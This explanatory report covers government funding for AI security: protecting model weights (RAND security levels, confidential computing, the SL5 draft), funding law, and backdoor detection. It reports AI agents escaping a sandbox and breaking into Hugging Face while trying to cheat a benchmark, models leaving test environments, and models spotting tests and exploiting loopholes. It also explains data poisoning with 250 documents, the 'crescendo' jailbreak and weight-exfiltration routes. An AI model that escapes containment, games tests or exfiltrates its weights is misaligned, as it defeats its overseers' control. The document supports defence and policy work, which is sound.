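# Government-funded tools to protect AI models, detect dangerous capabilities and prevent cyber and biological misuse

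## What are these tools, and why do governments pay for them?

Government-funded AI security tools are programs, devices, tests and services that governments wholly or partly pay for. They are meant to protect advanced AI models from theft and sabotage, find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and limit the harm if someone tries to use one that way. They range from encryption hardware to checks on orders for custom-made DNA. The US government tests advanced models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of the Commerce Department. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

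### Models, weights, safeguards and evaluations

The models in question are general-purpose AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses this term for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text or computer code. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models, and a small number of private companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

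An AI model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights until the model's output is good. Theft is a problem mainly because training is expensive and copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone may download and run these open-weight models.

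A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. The developer can train the model to refuse, or can put a filter between the model and its users. Neither method is fully reliable. According to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, partly because these systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones.

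An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The results are often not clear-cut. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, though the tests had not proved that they would. Testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

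### Where a tool can act

While the weights are on the developer's servers, the danger is theft. One defence is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a sealed region of the chip, so an intruder who controls the rest of the machine should get only scrambled data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field most needs, and placed confidential computing fourth for importance.

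During training, the danger is tampering, which means secretly changing a model or its training data so that the model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker might add doctored examples to the data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. A backdoor scanner searches the model for signs of such a trigger.

Before a model is released, its developer or a public body tests what it can do. For hacking, one tool is the cyber range, a closed imitation of a computer network that the model attacks while testers record how far it gets. For biology, testers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it.

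Once people are using the model, a classifier can label each request and each of the model's answers as dangerous or harmless, and block the dangerous ones. Attackers have ways round this. In the method that GAO lists as "crescendo", a user starts with innocent questions and moves towards the harmful one in steps too small for the classifier to block.

The last point lies outside the model. Someone who has instructions for making a pathogen may still need DNA, and the firms that make DNA to order can check each sequence and customer before they ship. This is called synthesis screening, and it works the same way whether the instructions came from an AI model or a library.

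Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, argue that no single safeguard can stop people from trying to develop weapons with AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026), they recommend several layers of protection: limits on access, screening of precursor materials, detection of misuse, then deterrence and response. For example, someone who runs a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can remove the developer's filters, which leaves the defence largely to the screening company, the network administrator or the public health laboratory.

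### What moved governments in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed a strong ability to break into computer systems. The Trump administration used export controls to hold back Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. In June the administration issued an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily let the government review frontier models before release.

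Then, in July, OpenAI lost control of a test. The company was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). It had intentionally left off safeguards that would have restrained the models (Branch, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*). OpenAI's agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself) got out of the sandbox, reached the internet, chained several software exploits together and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They spent more than two days inside its systems, according to The Straits Times' *CSA awards $5.6m to 13 projects developing cybersecurity tools* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July and said the agents were trying to cheat on a benchmark test.

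Two days later, Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House was following the case. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, soon cited the incident when they introduced a bill to require developers to build "kill switches" for rapid shutdown. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, told a House hearing that the intrusion underscored the urgency of the centre's work.

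The intrusion strengthened the argument for funding that some people already wanted. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) dates the committee's approval of Obernolte's bill to late June, weeks before the intrusion. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* recounts that he offered, then withdrew, an amendment at the same session to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million.

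At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had three times left their test environments and reached outside systems. In September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later, the British government announced a package of AI security funding, including more money for AISI. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* sets the announcement against that background. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency took a smaller step in November, making awards to 13 projects. One is software that maps which databases, tools and other agents a company's AI agent can reach, so that security staff can restrict its access.

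### The case for public money, and the case against it

The economic argument for government funding is that AI developers bear only part of the loss when a model is stolen. If a thief copies a frontier model, the developer loses a trade secret and perhaps some customers, but the hospitals and banks that the thief then attacks may lose far more. A company that buys security only up to the value of its own losses will therefore buy too little. Gekker and colleagues apply this argument to the most dangerous attackers. They say that AI companies face state threats beyond what any one company can handle, and that some protective measures make no commercial sense for the company that would have to pay for them. GAO observes a milder form of the same problem, with developers' incentives favouring performance over security.

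Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to AI companies and governments. They disclose that the partnerships and audits they recommend could enlarge the firm's market, and RAND asked the paper's independent reviewers to look for bias for that reason. Readers can judge the economic reasoning without trusting the authors, but the ranking, which puts public-private partnerships sixth for importance, is expert opinion and should be weighed as such.

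Senator Josh Hawley put the opposing principle to a hearing on 30 September: "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he asked why developers should not be liable for the damage their systems cause. Branch similarly argues that the July intrusion followed from OpenAI's own choices about what to build and how to test it, and that enforceable legal standards should govern such choices. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, challenged OpenAI to give $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence. None of the three was arguing directly about subsidies, but the same principle applies. Frontier developers are rich and profit from the models, and the law can make them pay to protect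 those models at little cost to the taxpayer.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of harm. Liability works well in a case like Hugging Face, where the culprit and victim are known and a large company can pay for the damage. It works poorly for a stolen model. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and someone uses them a year later to attack a power grid, the victims must prove which model was used and that its developer was careless. The damages from an epidemic could exceed everything the company owns, and compensation would arrive after people had died. Binding security standards avoid many of these problems because they apply before the harm occurs, but a public body with paid staff has to write them and check that companies meet them.

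Test results are a public good, because once a tester publishes them, every customer, rival and foreign government can use them, including those who paid nothing. No single company has reason to fund as many tests as all these users together would want, and a company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* compares AI testing to car safety testing, in which a federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The comparison makes the present arrangement look somewhat better than it is, since AP also reports that CAISI, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished results can still guide officials, but most of the public benefit is lost.

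A tester that charged developers a fee would depend for its income on the companies it judges. Good testers are also expensive. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the House that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more in the private sector.

The third argument for state involvement is that governments know things companies don't. Intelligence services may learn that a foreign government is planning to steal from a particular laboratory, and that information is classified. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share it with AI companies and to help vet the people who work with sensitive models. Companies can't buy either service on the market. This argument supports state involvement more than it supports a large budget, because a warning costs far less than a secure data centre.

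Critics of subsidy also have reason to worry about dependence. A company that expects the government to protect its model weights has less reason to protect them itself. The government can also come to depend on the companies. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL) will begin work with up to £200 million of in-kind support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has asked American policymakers to increase funding for CAISI. Governments can partly address dependence by spending public money on things no single firm would own, such as tests, standards and shared threat reports, and leaving ordinary security to the firms. Where the state does help pay for a company's defences, it can require a matching contribution, which reduces the temptation to free-ride but doesn't remove it.

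### Proposed, authorised, appropriated, spent

News about these tools presents funding figures with very different status side by side, and the amounts can differ widely, as they do for CAISI's budget.

A proposal is a budget request, a minister's plan or a bill that has not passed. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for 2027, partly for work on cyber, chemical and biological threats (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

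An authorisation is a law that establishes or continues a programme. It often contains the phrase "there is authorized to be appropriated", followed by an amount. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an authorisation provides no funding by itself, and that the amount serves as a procedural ceiling on what Congress may later grant. Obernolte's bill would be a law of this kind. In July it would have authorised $20 million a year, while he put the real need nearer $100 million. By late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) was reporting that the text gave $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, but a single Russian newspaper is weak evidence for a fivefold rise. With either amount, CAISI would still have to wait for an appropriation.

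An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit money, usually for one fiscal year. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reported in January that the congressional funding deal for 2026 gave NIST $55 million for AI research, including "up to $10 million" for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text for 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. When Congress is late, it can pass a continuing resolution, which typically holds agencies to the previous year's amount.

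Saturno notes that House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, separate the laws that authorise programmes from the laws that fund them, and that Congress may fund an activity that no earlier law has authorised. A programme can also be authorised but receive no money.

Even after Congress appropriates money, agencies still have to spend it. The Congressional Budget Office distinguishes an obligation, when an agency signs a contract or otherwise legally commits to pay, from an outlay, when it makes the payment. Funds expire if an agency doesn't commit them in time. Britain has different procedures but a similar gap between announcement and contract. The £180 million programme for defence and public computing covered in LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* began with two contracts worth £3.1 million and £2 million, together under 3% of the announced total.

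Model credits come from companies rather than public funds, and let the recipient use a company's models free of charge up to a stated value. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) advertises backing of up to £300 million for AIBL, of which £100 million is government funding. OpenAI would provide £100 million of the rest in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic would provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits can be used to run many analyses of genetic data, but not to pay a virologist or equip a laboratory. Their value in pounds depends on the company's price list, and providing them probably costs the company less than their stated value. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists the credits separately from the roughly £600 million of government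 funding in the British package.

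## How can a model's weights be protected from theft?

To steal a model, a thief has to get one very large file off the developer's computers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to do that, and later work on the problem takes most of its vocabulary from this report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. They also found real attacks that had used the vast majority of the methods, though these examples come from computer systems in general.

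### Routes to theft

One way to steal weights is to log in as an employee. An attacker can trick someone into typing a password into a fake page, guess a weak password, or find one that an engineer left exposed. The attacker can then use that account to gain wider permissions. In Operation Aurora, hackers used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other leading American companies.

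Software flaws can let an attacker in without a password, and many are old. The hackers who broke into the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix had come out. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker hasn't yet discovered or fixed, and states collect them. RAND warns against judging the danger by the price of a single flaw, such as $500,000 for one in the Chrome browser, because an intelligence service that already owns the flaw can use it again at little extra cost.

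A foreign intelligence service can steal weights without breaking in by bribing or blackmailing an employee, or by getting one of its own people hired. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible many of the 38 attack methods are, especially for states, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

Other attackers go through a supplier, for example by hiding malicious code in a software library the developer uses, or by compromising a contractor who has access to the data. Some attackers need to enter the building, or at least get a device into it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the machine it plugs into. Well-equipped intelligence services can also pick up the faint radio signals that computers leak. The most extreme attacks on the list are armed break-ins and military takeover.

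These routes are largely independent, so closing one doesn't make up for leaving another open. A developer with strong passwords and guards at every door can still lose the weights if someone leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server.

### Distillation: copying a model by querying it

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor opens accounts with the developer's service, sends a very large number of questions, and trains another model to produce similar answers. Encrypting and guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the competitor uses only the answers that the developer sells to anyone who pays.

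The copier gets an imitation that is good mainly at the kinds of task the questions covered, whereas a thief with the weights gets the model itself. The copier also has to own enough computing power to train the imitation, while the thief needs only enough to run the model.

RAND counts distillation among its 38 attack methods, but the defences against it apply to the service through which customers query the model, not to the storage of the weights. A developer can cap the number of queries from each account and block suspicious patterns, though a determined copier can spread the queries over many accounts. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were or how well the countermeasures worked, and RAND concluded that this uncertainty should worry anyone who needs firm assurance.

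### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by money, skill and infrastructure, and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. A system at a given level should stop the matching class of attacker and every weaker one. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures at this level |
|---|---|---|
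| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a commercial cloud provider's guarded data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick whatever target is easy | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; strict control of encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A restricted software interface to the weights, sweeps for hidden devices, an elite outside team that tries to break in, two independent layers of security |
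| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing, a hardware limit on outgoing data, isolated storage, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no outside network connection, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how high a priority the target is for the attacker. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. It rarely carries out the kind SL5 is meant to stop, and it assigns a dedicated team to study the target of each one.

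RAND offers the levels as benchmarks for security teams, not as a standard that a company can formally pass. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company's claim to have reached SL5 therefore depends much more on whose judgement one accepts than a claim to have reached SL2, which has a fairly clear meaning.

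### Where companies stand, and what thieves have taken

No organisation has reached SL5, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that works on SL5 with AI companies. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

It is less certain how far developers meet the lower levels of the scale. In 2024, many of RAND's experts understood that companies had already adopted many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, and wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures. That statement doesn't place any named company at a level. A customer or minister who wants to know whether a particular developer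 could keep out a criminal syndicate has to rely on the company's own account or pay for an inspection.

Few thefts of frontier models are publicly known. In 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights had leaked and could not be recovered. It cites press reports from March 2023, when a Meta language model leaked online, and January 2024, when the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak. Neither headline suggests that a foreign intelligence service was involved.

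This is weak evidence that weights are safe. Most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups go undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that victims and governments never disclosed the vast majority of the top-level state attacks the experts knew of. The published list will therefore miss the thefts that SL4 and SL5 are meant to prevent. The experts can't show their evidence, so outsiders have to take their claim partly on trust, but it fits the general pattern of espionage.

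### Few copies and few people

Most defences depend on knowing where the weights are. A developer gathers all copies onto a small number of servers, logs every access, and then restricts access as tightly as possible. Researchers and engineers use the model constantly, but few need to read or copy the full weights. The rest can work through a program that accepts a limited set of commands, such as running an input, and has no command for copying the weights.

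RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. The number matters less if access is through a well-designed interface, because a person who can only send inputs is much less dangerous than one who can open the file.

People with real access to the weights need vetting. The RAND benchmarks add an insider threat programme at SL3, and occasional integrity tests of employees and checks on investors at SL4. A private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government does for a security clearance, because it has no access to intelligence files and must obey privacy and employment law. It can ask for a detailed personal history, check it against lawful sources and interview references. This should catch a candidate with a false employment record, but probably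 not someone a foreign intelligence service has spent years preparing.

### Confidential computing and hardware that never releases the weights

A developer can use standard encryption to protect weights in storage and on the network. But the chip has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone who controls the host, the ordinary computer that contains the AI chip, could then read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

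*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI chip should protect a model's weights. The manufacturer embeds a secret identity key in the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and rejects anything unsigned. It then signs a record of what it has loaded. This step, called attestation, lets the owner of the weights verify remotely that the chip is genuine and unaltered before sending anything. The owner then sends the weights in encrypted form. The chip blocks the host computer's access to the relevant memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation, encrypts whatever has to leave, and only then restores access. Large models run on many chips at once, so the chips also have to encrypt the traffic between them.

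RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production use. By March 2026 commercial chips had some of the features. Thiergart and colleagues found that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking still depend on a protected region of the host's main processor, so these protections rely on the machine they are meant to guard against. Commercial makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products should resist, a serious omission when the thief might be a technician in the data centre.

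An attacker who controls the host may also be able to leak the weights gradually by running harmless, validly signed operations in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. One safeguard is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence, and researchers have built such a design. Another is to merge many operations into a few large blocks and verify each block. Both restrict what engineers can run, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether they will work for ordinary training and research.

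A stricter idea is a device that holds the weights and cannot release them. Banks already protect cryptographic keys this way, with hardware security modules that use a key on request but never output it. RAND recommends developing a similar device for AI, which would take in a question and output an answer. In the expert ranking by Gekker and colleagues, a tamper-proof weight module came eighth for importance and confidential computing came fourth. The same experts ranked at least six other projects above both for cost-effectiveness, including a shared library of security guidance and a set of incident playbooks. A government with a small budget would get more from these documents at first, because they are cheap and new chips take years to develop, but documents cannot keep the weights encrypted while a model runs.

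### A limit on outgoing data

The size of the weights makes them harder to steal. RAND estimated in 2024 that the largest models took up terabytes and expected them to grow. A developer can exploit this with a device that physically limits how much data can leave the servers holding the weights.

Copying one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of model weights over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second takes about 2.8 hours, so an intruder could finish in one evening. If the hardware lets out only one gigabyte a day, the same transfer takes 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. By then the developer has had many chances to notice, and the model is probably out of date.

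The limit's main attraction is that it works even if no alarm detects the intruder, provided the limit is set in hardware that the intruder can't reprogram from the network.

An attacker can still shorten the wait. Engineers often compress models by storing each weight with less precision, and a thief who cut the file to a quarter of its size this way, at some loss of quality, would need 250 days. If the thief controls four separate sites that hold the same weights, each can leak a different quarter of the compressed file, which cuts the time to about two months. Someone who walks out with a disk avoids the network limit altogether. The limit also does little to protect small secrets, such as the model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize. It doesn't stop distillation, which uses answers the model is supposed to send out, or sabotage, which involves sending data in.

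RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful and almost free of side effects, and others called them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Both views are reasonable, probably because the amount of text a model needs to send out depends so much on who uses it. One gigabyte of plain text is about 170 million English words, at six characters a word including the space, which is plenty for a laboratory whose own staff use the model. A public service with 100 million daily users who each receive 1,000 words would send out about 600 gigabytes a day, so a cap generous enough for the whole service would let the terabyte out in under two days. The developer could give each server a small cap instead, but then the protection depends on the attacker not controlling many servers at once. The limit therefore suits a model in internal use much better than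 one on sale to the public.

### The 2026 SL5 standard

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into instructions is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1, dated March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology set up in 2025. About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from frontier laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The people thanked in the acknowledgements include security chiefs or their deputies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse the text.

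The task force was privately funded. The institute credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, with supporting it. Several governments, including Germany's and Switzerland's, are among the institute's 2025 donors, but the institute doesn't link their gifts to the task force.

The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. They are designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft requires an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Within that network, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", where only code that has passed testing and been signed may run. Each enclave occupies a single building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. The draft leaves the figure for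 that limit as an open question, because the right number depends on the model's size and the expected attacker.

The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no windows where safety codes allow, double-door entrances that stop anyone from following an authorised person inside, shielding against leaked radio signals, and no wireless devices. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

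The company sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the form used for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The paper raises doubts about whether private vetting can ever be good enough, and leaves open how far a company may lawfully monitor employees in states such as California and Illinois.

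The draft also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a type of insider. The air gap and the data limit would work against it in the same way, but the draft leaves measures designed specifically for this danger to later versions.

An air-gapped network can't serve customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally, above all to automate AI research. If the laboratory also sells that model online, it has to keep another copy on servers outside the air gap, and a thief will target that copy. RAND had already said that serving a model publicly at SL5 would need more research and development. Developers also increasingly want to spread large training runs over several sites, but the draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted disks, which it acknowledges may make such training infeasible.

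Several of the measures take years, so the first version concentrates on them. Chip makers have to design security features before they finalise the silicon, so a laboratory that wants them has to negotiate while the chip is still being designed. An ordinary data centre is hard to convert into a shielded building, and a vetting department needs time to recruit and to examine people. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The task force's own page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, predicts that on the present path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. The task force's project depends on urgency, but the construction and chip schedules support this prediction.

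The SL5 Task Force plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier laboratories in 2026, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. Estimates of how much SL5 would slow research are guesses until engineers have tried to train and study a model inside such a building.

### What government has ordered, and what it has paid for

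Congress has dealt with weight theft mainly by giving instructions. Section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the director of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI technology against theft and sabotage by foreign states. The guidance must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would most help a hostile state, and set out ways to detect and recover from attacks. The director may work with companies on a voluntary basis and may provide computing resources. AGORA's archive of AI laws reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

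The section sets no deadline and specifies no funding. It requires the NSA to publish guidance "at unclassified or classified levels", so the agency could comply with a document that only selected companies and officials see. That may be sensible for material about foreign hacking methods, but it means the public can't easily judge whether the guidance is any good. The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for the work. Congress had written the center into law a year earlier, according to Lawfare.

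Section 1513 of the same act has more force because it works through contracts. It instructs the Secretary of Defense to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI that the department uses. The department has to weigh each requirement's costs against its benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Lawfare explains that the resulting standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. Developers that want the department's business will have to meet them, and can try to recover the expense in their prices. Public money could therefore pay for better security without a separate grant, but only for the department's suppliers, and perhaps only for the systems they sell to it.

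The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4656, would give the Pentagon more information about thefts of model weights. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them, credible evidence of an attempt, serious vulnerabilities, poisoned training data, backdoors, and cases in which a model tries to take its own weights. The Pentagon would therefore learn of attempts that a company might prefer to keep quiet. But the bill defines "covered contractors" as firms that develop or provide frontier models for the Pentagon, so a laboratory with valuable weights but no defence contract would fall outside that definition.

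None of these texts provides money for secure chips or buildings. The proposals to fund them come from outside government. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme of work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States has the option of SL5 if it needs it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would be a natural funder of new chips, and the SL5 Task Force lists proposals for partnerships with "agencies like DARPA" among its expected outcomes. Both the national programme and the partnerships are plans to ask for money rather than contracts.

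The government could also contribute more than money. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the NSA certifies encryption devices for government use that are stronger than the ones their draft requires, but only the government and its contractors can obtain them. Trusted Foundry, a Pentagon scheme for vetted chip makers, is likewise closed to private companies without a government contract, and security clearances and classified warnings largely are too. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies that its buildings meet the standard, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. An inspection by an independent government team would cost little compared with a new data centre, and it would give customers and officials more assurance than the company's word.

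## How can tampering with a model be detected?

An intruder who reaches a developer's servers can change a model as well as copy it. A saboteur may not need to break in, because language models learn largely from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Ordinary tests can easily miss tampering, since a model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

### How a backdoor gets in

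In published research, the usual way to insert a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the model learns the backdoor from doctored training examples. A harmless example comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its testers put a chosen phrase into some of the questions in a set of questions and answers, and added an advertisement for a fictional product to the matching answers. A language model trained on this set answered normally when the phrase was absent. When the phrase was present, the model answered correctly and then added an advertisement, often for a product related to the question. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, notes that the model also invented advertisements it had not seen in training.

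An attacker who can change a model's weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. In one experiment described in the TrojAI report, researchers directly edited two language models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights), using only 15 clean examples and a poisoned version of each. The triggers often had a success rate near 100%, and the models' normal performance barely changed. Attackers can also hide a backdoor in the structure of the network, but a buyer can find that more easily by comparing the structure with the published design.

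Known cases of sabotage outside the laboratory are rare. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code. The other insider cases they cite are thefts.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had assumed so, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. The experiment was the largest of its kind at the time.

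In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

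For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An earlier study had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1%, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could plant 250 web pages, but few people could plant 155,000 unnoticed.

The behaviours tested were narrow. One was producing gibberish, which is easy to measure but also easy for a user to notice. In a second experiment, a 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The same pattern held when finished models were fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Nobody knows yet whether a complicated behaviour, such as an agent sabotaging software only in certain settings, would need more examples.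 The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is also small for a frontier model.

The study doesn't show that a backdoor planted this way would survive the safety training that developers do before release. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive standard safety training, and that training against bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. They inserted those backdoors after the main training, however, so Souly and colleagues treat the question as open.

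### Searching for the trigger

A defender who has only the finished model can try to reconstruct the trigger, a method called trigger inversion. For an image classifier, a program pastes a patch of random pixels onto ordinary pictures and adjusts the patch until the model puts all the pictures in the same wrong category. It repeats this for every category. Most categories need a large patch, so if a very small one is enough for, say, "speed limit", someone may have trained the model to react to it.

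Language models make this search much harder. A program can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether the result improves, but it can't change a word by a small amount in the same way. BERT, an early language model, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments, which can form about 28 trillion different sequences of three. A classifier also has a fixed list of wrong answers to check, whereas a language model could have learned to produce any text. Each trial takes more computation as the model grows. The trigger may also be a whole topic rather than a phrase, and researchers have built backdoors that respond to topics such as computer science.

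One TrojAI team built a tool, BAIT, that searches for the planted output. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger tends to complete that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with the same words after many unrelated prompts. On 125 language models, it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while adapted older methods averaged 0.61. The team had made most of those models itself. Because BAIT depends on a fixed sentence, it has much less to find in a model that writes a new advertisement each time it is triggered.

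### Looking for traces in the weights

The second family of methods, weight analysis, examines a model's weights without running the model. The defender collects many models known to be clean and many known to have backdoors, measures statistical properties of their weights, and trains a detector to tell the two groups apart. This approach is fast and works best on small models.

The changes that create a backdoor in a large model are tiny compared with the ordinary variation among its billions of weights. The defender also needs comparable models to calibrate a detector, and nobody will train hundreds of frontier models, half of them with backdoors, for that purpose. TrojAI could supply 1,000 training models for its first round on image classifiers, but only 12 for its first round on large language models.

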